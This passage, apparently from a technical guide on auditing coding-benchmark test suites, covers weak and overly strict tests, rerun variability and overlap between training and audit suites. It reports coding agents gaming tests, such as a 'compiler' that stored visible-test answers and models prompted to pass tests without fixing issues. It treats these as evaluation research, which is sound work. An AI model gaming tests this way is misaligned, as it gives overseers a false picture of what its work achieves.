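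One of the faulty original solutions checks whether a date is valid. It rejects December 31, 1999, because its author left out a pair of brackets and Python evaluates "and" before "or". None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the error. Comparing two separately written solutions is a good way to find such bugs, though it can't reveal an error that both contain.

### Tested features in new combinations

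An auditor can also write tests that combine familiar features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

The agent sees tests that check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test checks all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, and each task's reference implementation passes both suites.

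The measure is the difference between two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

Here $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes, and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of held-out tests it passes. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. Each kind of query worked on its own, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

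Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so those tests barely separated good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. (The abstract gives 28 and omits that the figure describes the worst tenth of runs.) Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

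Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and argue that any positive value shows an agent gaming the visible tests. This seems too strong, because combining features is harder than building them separately, so an honest programmer of limited skill would also have a gap. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most extreme was a "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests and scored 97% on them and 0% on the held-out tests.

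They also added combination tests to the visible suite. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could combine the features once the visible tests covered combinations. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. A gap is good evidence that the visible score overstates a program's quality, but it doesn't show why.

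Tests that combine features use new inputs by design, and they check how features interact, which suites that test each feature separately often miss. The audit and training suites must still agree with the same reference implementation, so an error in that implementation can end up in both.

Even an audit suite from an outside source can contain training tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's C compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler's developers had used the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs for testing compilers, during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its 299 held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Most failures came from 61 tests of whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, which the torture suite doesn't cover.

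Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, and the compiler passes that whole suite. If it also passed those 150 here, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The gap on tests its developers had not used would then be about 31 points, more than twice the published figure.

### Running the tests on programs with known verdicts

An auditor can check tests from any source by running them on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. The reference solution and correct programs that solve the task differently should pass every test, and each incorrect program should fail at least one.

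Much of the evidence about these checks comes from repository tasks. The model receives the code of a real software project and an issue (a bug report or change request), and must write a patch that resolves it. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the patch that the project's developers adopted. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task has tests that fail before the gold patch and pass after it, plus regression tests that pass before and after.

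Running new tests on the gold patch, the official fix for a task, can expose errors in the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write additional tests for tasks whose suites accepted wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Rajan examined six of these failures and found an ordinary bug behind each, such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

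A new test must also fail on the wrong patch that it is supposed to catch. Rajan used a model judge to predict whether each test would block its wrong patch, then ran the tests. The judge predicted "blocks" in 61 cases that could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those predictions were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the test failed on the gold patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches. In one run, the judge classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often such repairs work, but they show that an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's judgment when running a test can settle the question.

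An auditor can get programs known to be wrong by planting small bugs in a correct one, such as changing "<" to "≤", or by collecting wrong programs that models have written. Liu and colleagues compared these options when they looked for a much smaller version of HumanEval+. They chose tests by three criteria and graded GPT-4's programs with each selection.

| How the tests were chosen | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
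|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original tests plus enough to run every branch of the reference solution | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original tests plus enough to catch the planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Original tests plus enough to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen to catch other models' mistakes caught most of GPT-4's additional errors with fewer than 14 tests per task, while tests that ran every branch of the code caught few. Real wrong programs are therefore the best material for checking a suite, as long as they resemble the programs it will grade. For an audit of trained policies, that means including samples from late in training.

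When a grader checks numbers rather than code, an auditor can corrupt a correct output instead. Rajan produced 780 altered outputs for 40 scientific tasks by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs. A language model's separate attempts to fool the graders had exposed none of these five weaknesses.

### How many wrong patches a suite accepts

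Rajan also measured how often the tests of SWE-bench Verified accept a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to three patches for each of 49 tasks, with instructions to pass the tests without solving the issue. The tests accepted 25 patches across 14 tasks. Some of these repeated the gold patch, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both on a set of inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were equivalent to the gold patch. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, the tests accepted at least one patch that behaved differently.

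A stronger search finds more differences. Rajan repeated the experiment three times with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing the model part of the gold patch. The last column counts only tasks where the difference appears on an input that the issue itself describes.

| Search | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Difference on an input from the issue |
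|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Such a rate depends on both the tests and the search, so it means little without the name of the model that searched. The bottom row is probably closest to training, where a policy doesn't see the gold patch. In those runs, 28 of the 91 passing patches matched the gold patch, either because the model remembered it or because the shortest way to pass the tests was to fix the bug. Without a check against the gold patch, an auditor would have counted these correct patches as proof of weak tests.

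A patch can also behave differently from the gold patch without being wrong, because an issue rarely specifies everything and two sensible developers may handle an unusual input differently. A person who read the patches from the first search found one they considered an evasion of the task in only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks are the first in the dataset's order, excluding one whose gold patch failed in Rajan's setup, and they come from only two of the 12 projects, so none of these rates is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

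These searches asked a model to cheat, which most policies are not told to do. Rajan therefore also examined patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model whose developers had kept each patch because it passed the tests. Of the 873 patches Rajan could check, 19.4% behaved differently from the gold patch on a case described in the issue. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Combining this review with one by a second model gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how Rajan combined them. In 15 of the cases that the first reviewer considered harmless, the training patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

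No person labeled these cases, and the reviewers were all models from one family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared tendencies. A person can settle disputed cases by reading the code, as Zhang did for false positives on MBPP, but that takes far longer.

The error rate an audit finds depends heavily on what it counts as an error. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of repository tasks, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from leading models. In 542 of them (40%), the patch behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement of the task. After two rounds of review by models, only 12 (0.9%) remained as confirmed wrong fixes. According to Rajan, an audit called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using generated tests that the reference patch passes. The two audits examined different models and attempts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.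 But a test that the reference patch passes can still check for behavior that a correct patch doesn't need, and Rajan's procedure may dismiss real errors, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures.

### Correct patches that a suite rejects

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

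In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One suite, for example, imports a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that fixes the problem but uses a different function name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one case, the gold patch resolved three issues and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

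The 59.4% (82 tasks) applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%.

Overly strict tests bias a comparison toward policies that have seen the official solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it used information about the parameter from a later release of the software.

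OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Coding agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Software engineers also reviewed them and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults in those went uncounted.

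These totals include both kinds of error. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers listed as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Someone who reads failed attempts will notice tests that are too strict first, since a patch that passes gives no sign that anything is wrong.

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which Rajan reports took 404 engineer hours. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch. For each of these 23, Rajan produced a new test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails. The tests for another 35 tasks accepted a patch whose correctness Rajan's checks couldn't determine.

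The surest way to find overly strict grading is to run the grader on correct patches that differ from the gold patch, which is the official fix. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a grader can look sound without this check. Developers often cut a grader off from the internet, partly so that agents can't download the gold patch, and supply the software libraries that the gold patch needs. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a grader of this type and tried it on 11 tasks in which the gold patch changes the project's list of libraries. The gold patch passed on all 11.

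Ding and colleagues then ran 15 model-written patches that the benchmark had previously accepted. Six failed, and all six passed again once the grader had the libraries they needed. The tasks were chosen because trouble seemed likely, so 6 out of 15 doesn't estimate how common the problem is. In a broader sample, they tested a simpler way of grading offline, and it rejected none of the 59 accepted patches it could have affected. With so few patches, the true rejection rate could still be almost 5%.

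In all these cases, "correct" means only that the benchmark's own tests accepted the patch. If those tests are weak, some of the alternatives are wrong, and an auditor who loosens the grader to accept them makes the grader worse. Someone should read the alternatives before using them as a standard.

### Verdicts that change on a second run

A test can also pass in one run and fail in another on the same patch, because the result depends on the machine, the installed software or a website the test contacts. To find out how much this matters, Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses SWE-bench tasks to compare its versions. They ran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

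Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three runs with four processors. Another 23 (1.2%) gave the same verdict in all six runs, but that verdict differed from the original record. Seven of these followed a change in the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that needed a web page, which the isolated machines couldn't reach. The remaining seven had no clear cause, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine. When Ding and colleagues repeated the work with newly built copies of the software environment, the majority verdict changed for 16 evaluations (0.83%).

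None of this changed which version of the agent came first or how three variants of the system ranked. The winning version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favor to close the gap. Changed verdicts matter more when scores are closer. Zhang's margin for a harmful loss was 1.5 points. If one arm's audit ran in a rebuilt environment and 0.83% of its verdicts changed in the same direction, its score would shift by 0.83 points, more than half of that margin.

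All arms of the comparison should run in the same environment, with the same test list and computing resources. The auditor can run each task's gold patch several times beforehand and exclude tasks where it doesn't always pass. Ding and colleagues recommend deciding on such exclusions in advance, after one of their follow-up studies was inconclusive because a gold patch crashed in one of its three baseline runs. The auditor should report any exclusions with the results, because they change which tasks the audit score describes. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines.

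## What training and audit suites can share, and how to detect it

An audit suite with no faulty tests can still give a misleading comparison if training used some of the same tests to determine rewards. Two suites with no tests in common can also overlap by sharing a task, a source of inputs or a mistaken reference solution.

### Eight kinds of sharing

The table lists kinds of overlap, from those easiest to see in the suites to those that may not be detectable there. The examples are invented, and several use MBPP task 11 (remove the first and last occurrence of a character) and task 806 (find the longest run of capital letters).

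| What the suites share | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A whole test | Both contain the input ("PHP", "P") with the output "H" | The text of the tests |
| An input, but not its expected output | For "Aaa" in task 806, one suite expects 1 and the other 0 | The inputs alone |
| Equivalent inputs | One suite has ("PHP", "P") and the other has ("XYX", "X") | Normalized inputs, and the programs each test rejects |
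| A task, or a near copy of it | A "held-out" task is task 11 with "letter" in place of "character" | The task statements |
| A repository | The training issues and the audit issues come from one Python project | Project names |
| An input generator | One program alters seed inputs for both suites | Records of how the tests were made |
| A reference solution | The faulty solution to task 806 supplies both suites' expected outputs | A second, independent solution |
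| Exposure in pretraining | The model read the task and its solution on the web | Mostly outside the suites |

A search for identical tests misses the second kind, because the expected outputs differ. But a policy that learned in training to return 1 for "Aaa" will fail the audit on that input. *Unify and Triumph* (2025) studies tests generated by language models in several programming languages and examines how many are equivalent, how many are different and how many contradict each other. Contradictions are worth looking for because at least one of the two tests is wrong, unless the task permits both outputs.

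Some equivalent inputs are the same value in different notation, such as 3 and 3.0, or a list and a tuple with the same elements. A program can convert these to a common form. Others are different values, such as ("PHP", "P") and ("XYX", "X"), but almost any program that passes one test will pass the other, since few programs treat P and X differently. The auditor can discover this kind of equivalence only by running programs on both inputs.

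### Finding shared inputs

A short program can find most identical inputs. The auditor proceeds in six steps:

1. Pair each audit task with the same task in the training set. MBPP+ keeps MBPP's task numbers, which makes this easy. The comparison should stay within a task, because the input 5 in an exercise on prime numbers has nothing to do with the input 5 in an exercise on circles.
2. Extract the input from each test with a parser, which reads code as a structure instead of a string of characters. A text search would treat `f("PHP","P")` and `f('PHP', 'P')` as different.
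3. Normalize types and order, so that the same value always has the same form.
4. Turn each input into a hash, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same input. Hashes make long inputs quick to compare. They also let two organizations compare private suites without exchanging them, although an outsider can recover a short input by hashing likely guesses.
5. For each task, remove duplicates within each suite and list the hashes that occur in both.
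6. Read the matches and compare their expected outputs.

For tests written as Python assertions, the second step takes a few lines:

```python
import ast

def test_input(test, function):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(test)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call) and getattr(node.func, "id", "") == function:
            return [ast.literal_eval(arg) for arg in node.args]
```

This returns `["PHP", "P"]` when given the third test of task 11 and the name `remove_Occ`. It searches for the call by name because some assertions wrap it in another function, such as one that sorts the output. It can't read an input that the test computes, such as `[0] * 1000000`, so the auditor has to execute that part of the test.

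Normalization requires the most judgment. Python counts 1, 1.0 and True as equal but prints them differently, so comparing values and comparing printed text give different numbers of matches. If a task asks for the common elements of two lists, rearranging either list or swapping the two leaves the answer unchanged, so the auditor can sort them before comparing. Order matters in task 11, where "abcda" and "aabcd" are different tests even though they contain the same letters. An auditor can run the comparison once with strict rules and once with loose ones, and report both counts.

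Competition problems usually supply the input as a block of text, which needs little more than tidying of spaces and line endings before it can be compared. Tests for repository tasks are harder to compare because one test may create several objects, change them and call many functions, so it has no single input to extract. The auditor can instead compare the code of the test functions and the parts of the project they call, but whether two tests match is then a matter of degree.

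### Three measures of overlap

Suppose that, for one task, $A$ is the set of distinct audit inputs and $T$ is the set of distinct training inputs. The overlap can be divided by the size of either suite or by the size of the two combined, and the last of these is called Jaccard similarity:

$$\text{audit share} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{training share} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A \cup T|}$$

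Suppose a task has 3 training tests and 105 audit tests, and 2 tests appear in both suites. The audit share is 2 out of 105, or 1.9%, and the training share is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The Jaccard similarity is 2 out of 106, which is also 1.9%.

Jaccard similarity alone would make these suites look almost unrelated, although the audit repeats most of the training suite. When one suite is much larger than the other, Jaccard similarity is close to the larger suite's share and adds little to it. The audit share shows how much of the audit is new, and the training share shows how much of the training grader the audit repeats.

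How you average over tasks can matter even more. Suppose one task has 10 audit tests, 5 of them shared, and another has 990, none of them shared. Pooling all the tests gives an audit share of 0.5%, but averaging the two tasks' shares gives 25%. If each task counts equally in the final score, the 25% figure is the relevant one, and a list of the worst-affected tasks is more useful still.

All three measures also weight every test equally. As the reduced version of HumanEval+ showed, a few well-chosen tests can catch most of the errors. If the 2 shared tests are among the few that reject many programs, an audit share of 1.9% understates their effect.

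### What MBPP and HumanEval share with their extensions

Zhang reports that the original and extra tests for MBPP are "fully disjoint" on 313 of 378 tasks, so they overlap on the other 65 (17%). For HumanEval, they are disjoint on only 71 of 164 tasks and overlap on the other 93 (57%). HumanEval has more original tests per task than MBPP and about seven times as many extra tests, so there are more chances for a match.

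Zhang identifies the two suites by the names of the dataset's two input lists, `base_input` and `plus_input`, so "disjoint" most naturally means that no input occurs in both lists, whatever the expected outputs. The exact count depends on the rules for comparing inputs. Anyone who needs it for another purpose should recompute it from the public dataset and state the rules used.

These are counts of tasks, and a task may share only one test. An MBPP task with 3 original and 105 extra tests has an audit share of about 1% if one test is shared and just under 3% if all three original tests are.

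Much of this overlap is also harmless in Zhang's experiment. Neither arm trained on the 128 held-out tasks among the 378 MBPP tasks, or on any HumanEval task, so no test for those tasks determined a reward. The HumanEval overlap would matter if a developer trained a policy on HumanEval's original tests and then used the extension to audit it on the same tasks.

Programs' results also indicate how the suites are related. If the extra tests included all the original ones, with the same expected outputs and the same way of comparing them, no program could pass the extra tests and fail an original one. But across all the runs that Zhang trained on the extra tests, 987 of 70,431 rewarded programs (1.4%) did so, on 25 tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), a study of drawing many answers from a model and keeping one that passes, excluded 29 MBPP+ tasks for the same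 reason. On these tasks, the original suite checks something that the extension doesn't, although that may only be a stricter comparison of outputs.

### Inputs that any author would choose

Some matches are weak evidence that one suite was copied from the other. Two people who have never seen each other's tests will both try an empty list and the number 0. A function that takes a single true-or-false value has only two possible inputs, so any two thorough suites for it will include both.

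The number of matches expected by chance depends on how many inputs are possible. Suppose a task accepts whole numbers from 1 to 20, the training suite uses 3 of them and the audit suite uses 10. If the inputs were chosen at random, the suites would share 3 × 10 / 20 = 1.5 of them on average. For strings of ten random letters, the expected number is practically zero, so even one match would need an explanation. An auditor learns much more about the suites' origins from finding "hellolloll" in both than from finding an empty string in both.

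Two suites can both include a trivial input, such as the empty list, by coincidence, so the auditor should give such matches little weight when judging whether the suites have independent authors. The auditor should still include them in the overlap count, because the policy received rewards that depended on those inputs during training.

Loose normalization causes a different kind of false alarm. If the auditor sorts all lists before comparing them, [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3] match. For a sorting exercise, these are different tests, because a program that returns its input unchanged fails the first and passes the second.

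### Checking whether the audit tests catch anything new

Two suites with no input in common may still reject almost the same programs. To find out, the auditor can run a large collection of wrong programs through both. Suppose that 200 wrong programs produce these counts:

| | Audit suite rejects | Audit suite accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Training suite rejects | 118 | 2 |
| Training suite accepts | 32 | 48 |

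The 32 programs in the lower left would have earned a reward in training but fail the audit. If that number were close to zero, the audit would mostly give the same verdicts as the training grader, however different its inputs looked. Under all-tests scoring, the 32 rejections must come from fresh tests (audit tests whose inputs are not in the training suite), because a program that passes the training suite has already passed the shared tests. This assumes that the shared tests have the same expected outputs in both suites.

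The auditor should also record which tests reject the 32 programs. If a single test accounts for 30 of them, the audit depends heavily on that test, and someone should check its expected output.

The labels "wrong" and "correct" must come from outside both suites, or the check is circular. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends collecting independently checked correct programs and independently built faulty ones, then reporting the share of each group that a suite rejects, which is 1 − TPR for the correct programs and 1 − FPR for the faulty ones. Reporting both reveals when a suite catches many faults only because it also rejects correct programs. The faults should also not have been used to build the suite. The same paper warns that textual similarity does not establish whether a test detects a fault, so it is worth running programs even after a careful comparison of inputs.

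Zhang used a version of this check before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each MBPP task. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones, or 13.7% after excluding known faults in the tests. So the extra tests add a good deal to the originals, even though the two sets share inputs on some tasks.

However, these programs had no independent labels, so a defect in a suite could be mistaken for a new detection. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks, separate from the 29 mentioned above, because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended suite. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on large numbers. In a simple count, all those programs would have been counted as incorrect programs that only the extended suite catches.

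The check also needs enough programs per task. Three tasks, one for each model that Zhang studied, showed no false positives in the initial check but a false-positive rate above one half during training. The untrained models had rarely passed these tasks' original tests, so the initial check covered at most four programs per task. Finding no false positives among four programs is compatible with a true rate of 60%. When Zhang added the programs written during training, false positives appeared on 74 tasks that had previously shown none. Those tasks had a median of 14 passing programs in the initial check, and finding no false positives among 14 is still compatible with a true rate of about 23%.

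One model's programs predict another model's mistakes fairly well. The per-task share of passing programs that failed the extra tests correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the three model families. An auditor can therefore start with existing programs and add samples from the trained policies later.

*Testuary* (2026) shows that separately generated suites can be largely redundant. It combined up to 25 independently generated suites for each program file and measured the mutation score, the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch. One suite caught 70.4% of the bugs on average, and all 25 together caught 83.0%. Most of the increase came from the first five suites.

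These figures set a minimum on the average overlap between two suites. Two suites together can't catch more bugs than all 25 suites do, so on average both must catch at least 70.4 + 70.4 − 83.0 = 57.8% of the bugs, which is at least 82% of what either catches alone. If each suite caught bugs independently at the same rate, two would catch about 91%. Some planted changes may not affect a program's behavior, and no test could catch those. Even so, fresh inputs are not enough, because an audit suite made by the same method as the training suite may catch few of the programs that the training suite misses.

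### Comparing task statements

Held-out tasks need their own check for overlap, because a task with a new number may be a reworded training task. The simplest method is exact matching. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems from the TACO collection and audited them on problems from three other collections. They normalized the spaces in the training prompts, compared each one with every audit prompt, and removed exact matches from the training set. They describe this as standard practice.

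Exact matching rarely produces false positives, but it misses a lot of overlap. For example, a training question might ask for the price of one pen if 12 pens cost $18, and an audit question might be identical except that 15 pens cost $45. The texts differ, so both questions remain. A changed name, an added hint or an instruction about how to format the answer also prevents a match.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used five checks on mathematics questions and treated a pair of questions as a candidate if any check found a match. The rules for the middle three checks came from an earlier project, Light-R1, and the rule for the last check came from another, OpenThoughts.

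| Check | Two texts match if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | They are identical after normalization | Any change of wording or numbers |
| Exact text without digits | They are identical apart from digits | Any change of wording |
| Word sequence | They share 32 consecutive words | Short texts, and long ones with frequent small changes |
| Token sequence | They share 13 consecutive tokens | Texts reworded throughout |
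| Edit similarity | They score at least 75 out of 100 | Rewording, and a copied question inside a much longer text |

Edit similarity here counts the characters that one would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. If that number is $d$ and the texts have $m$ and $n$ characters, the score is

$$100\left(1 - \frac{d}{m+n}\right)$$

A high score doesn't guarantee that two tasks are the same. "Remove the first occurrence of a character from a string" and "Remove the last occurrence of a character from a string" need different programs, but they differ by only 5 insertions and deletions out of 111 characters, for a score of about 95. A programmer could also describe either exercise in entirely new words without any of the five checks detecting the overlap.

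The thresholds also depend on the length of the texts. A run of 32 matching words is strong evidence of overlap between long mathematics questions, but two programming exercises of 20 words each are too short to share one. An auditor who applies these checks to a collection like MBPP would have to use shorter runs and accept more false alarms.

Li, Zhao and colleagues reviewed the candidates manually. They kept exact duplicates and clear long overlaps, and kept other matches only if the shared text was specific to the problem. They rejected pairs that shared only answer-format instructions, generic definitions, runs of numbers, variable notation or code for diagrams. Questions that followed the same template with different numbers could still count as matches.

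The table shows what remained for two training sets, DeepScaleR and OpenThoughts-Math, and the two benchmarks with any matches. Four smaller benchmarks had none.

| Training set | Benchmark | Matching training questions | Matching benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | MATH-500 | 145 (0.36%) | 67 of 500 (13.4%) |
| DeepScaleR | OlympiadBench | 18 (0.04%) | 17 of 675 (2.5%) |
| OpenThoughts-Math | MATH-500 | 0 | 0 of 500 |
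| OpenThoughts-Math | OlympiadBench | 11 (0.03%) | 3 of 675 (0.4%) |

As with test inputs, the overlap rate depends on which set is the denominator. Fewer than four in a thousand DeepScaleR questions match anything in MATH-500, but those matches cover more than one in eight MATH-500 questions.

### Did the matching questions change the result?

Finding an overlap doesn't establish that it affected a comparison. Li, Zhao and colleagues checked this for a training method that uses no rewards. A model answers the training questions, and training then makes those answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. The updated model wrote each new batch of answers in one arm, while the original model wrote all of them in the other. Both arms used DeepScaleR questions, and the table shows their average accuracy on MATH-500.

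| MATH-500 questions | Updated model writes answers | Original model writes answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 65.0% | 40.7% | 24.4 points |
| 67 flagged as matches | 66.6% | 47.0% | 19.6 points |
| 433 unflagged | 64.8% | 39.7% | 25.1 points |

The first arm's advantage was slightly smaller on the flagged questions than on the rest, although the 95% interval for the flagged questions is wide, from 13.1 to 26.1 points. If the overlap had produced the advantage, it should have been large on the flagged questions and small on the rest. Both arms scored higher on the flagged questions, perhaps because of the overlap or because those questions are easier.

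The auditor might also have flagged the wrong questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore asked how small the difference could become if they removed any 67 of the 500 questions. With $N$ questions, an average difference of $\bar d$ and $M$ questions removed, the remaining difference is at least

$$\frac{N\bar d - M}{N - M}$$

where differences run from −1 to 1. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the first arm answered all the removed questions correctly every time and the second arm never did. For 67 questions, it gives 12.7 points. Using the actual results and removing the 67 questions with the largest differences gives 16.2 points, so no set of that size explains the whole advantage.

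This bound is easy to calculate and would work equally well for an audit of test suites, but it depends on how many overlapping questions the search missed. The guaranteed difference falls to zero at about 122 overlapping questions, so if the five checks found only half of the true matches, the bound would no longer rule out overlap as the explanation.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. The main method averaged 55.0 across six benchmarks when trained on DeepScaleR and 55.2 when trained on OpenThoughts-Math, which has far fewer matches. In another run, Li, Zhao and colleagues first removed every candidate match from DeepScaleR, including those a manual review would have cleared, and training then raised the average from 38.1 to 55.2. That run did not exactly repeat the main one, and they reconstructed its scores from rounded records.

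The finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning on tests. In the training it covers, the model gets no feedback on which of its answers are right, so seeing a benchmark question teaches it less than hundreds of graded attempts would. A developer who trains with rewards should repeat the comparison of flagged and unflagged tasks instead of relying on this result.

### Sharing that the tests don't reveal

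Two issues from the same software project can have different tests and no text in common. A policy trained on one may still have learned where the project keeps its code, which helper functions it uses and what its tests usually check. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects, so randomly dividing its tasks into training and audit sets would put most projects in both. Dividing the tasks by project avoids this overlap, but the audit then covers fewer projects.

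To detect a shared input generator, the auditor needs to know how both suites were made. Without that information, the best available sign is that the audit rejects few wrong programs that the training tests accept. These wrong programs should come from models or people, because bugs planted by a tool may be the kind the generator exposes well.

A mistake in a shared reference solution gives both suites the same wrong expected outputs, so comparing the suites can't expose it. Finding it takes a separately written solution, as with HumanEval+.

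Exposure during pretraining is the hardest kind to establish, because developers rarely publish all of a model's training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore say that "unflagged" means only that their audit found no match. When all arms start from the same model, they start with the same exposure, so comparing them is fairer than relying on any single score. Training could still strengthen memorization more in one arm than in another.

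An auditor can reduce the risk of exposure by using tasks written after the model's training data ends. The auditor can also check for memorization by asking the starting model to reproduce a solution from the task's title alone. A word-for-word match on a long, distinctive solution is strong evidence of exposure, but a one-line match is not, because many bugs have only one obvious fix.

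## How overlap distorts gains and grader error rates

An auditor who knows which audit tests also occur in the training suite can calculate how much those tests could distort the results. The possible distortion depends on how the audit scores a program, and it differs between a policy's gain and a grader's error rates.

### Gains under fraction scoring

Suppose a share $w$ of a task's audit tests also occurs in the training suite, and the rest are fresh. Under fraction scoring, a program's audit score is a weighted average of its pass rates on the shared and fresh tests, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. The weights are the same before and after training, so they also apply to the gain:

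$$G_{\text{measured}} = w\,G_{\text{shared}} + (1-w)\,G_{\text{fresh}}$$

If $w$ is 0.3 and training raises the pass rate by 20 points on the shared tests and 5 points on the fresh ones, the audit measures a gain of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. Someone who assumes all the tests are fresh will think the policy gained 9.5 points on tests it was never rewarded for passing, almost twice the actual 5.

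The distortion is $w\,(G_{\text{shared}} - G_{\text{fresh}})$, or 4.5 points here. It is zero if the two gains are equal, however large the overlap. It can also be negative, because training can teach the policy to fail the shared audit tests if the two suites expect different outputs for the same inputs. If the policy loses 20 points on those tests and still gains 5 on the fresh ones, the audit measures a loss of 2.5 points.

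The formula holds for each task separately, but applying it to averages over tasks can give the wrong answer. Suppose two tasks have overlaps of 50% and 10%, gains of 35 and 5 points on the shared tests, and gains of 5 points each on the fresh tests. The average overlap is 30% and the average shared gain is 20 points, as before, so the formula gives a measured gain of 9.5 points. The actual measured gains are 20 and 5 points, which average 12.5. The formula's result is too low because the task with more overlap also had the larger shared gain.

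### Gains under all-tests scoring

Under all-tests scoring, one failed test fails the whole program, so the share of tests that overlap says little about the distortion. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs before training and 100 after:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass all fresh tests | 40 | 40 |
| Programs that pass all fresh and all shared tests | 30 | 40 |

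The score on the full audit suite rises by 10 points, while the score on the fresh tests does not change. Before training, ten programs passed every fresh test but failed a shared one. The policy may have fixed a bug that only the shared tests expose, or it may have learned to treat those inputs as special cases. Since training rewarded the policy for passing the shared tests, passing them in the audit is not independent evidence of a real improvement.

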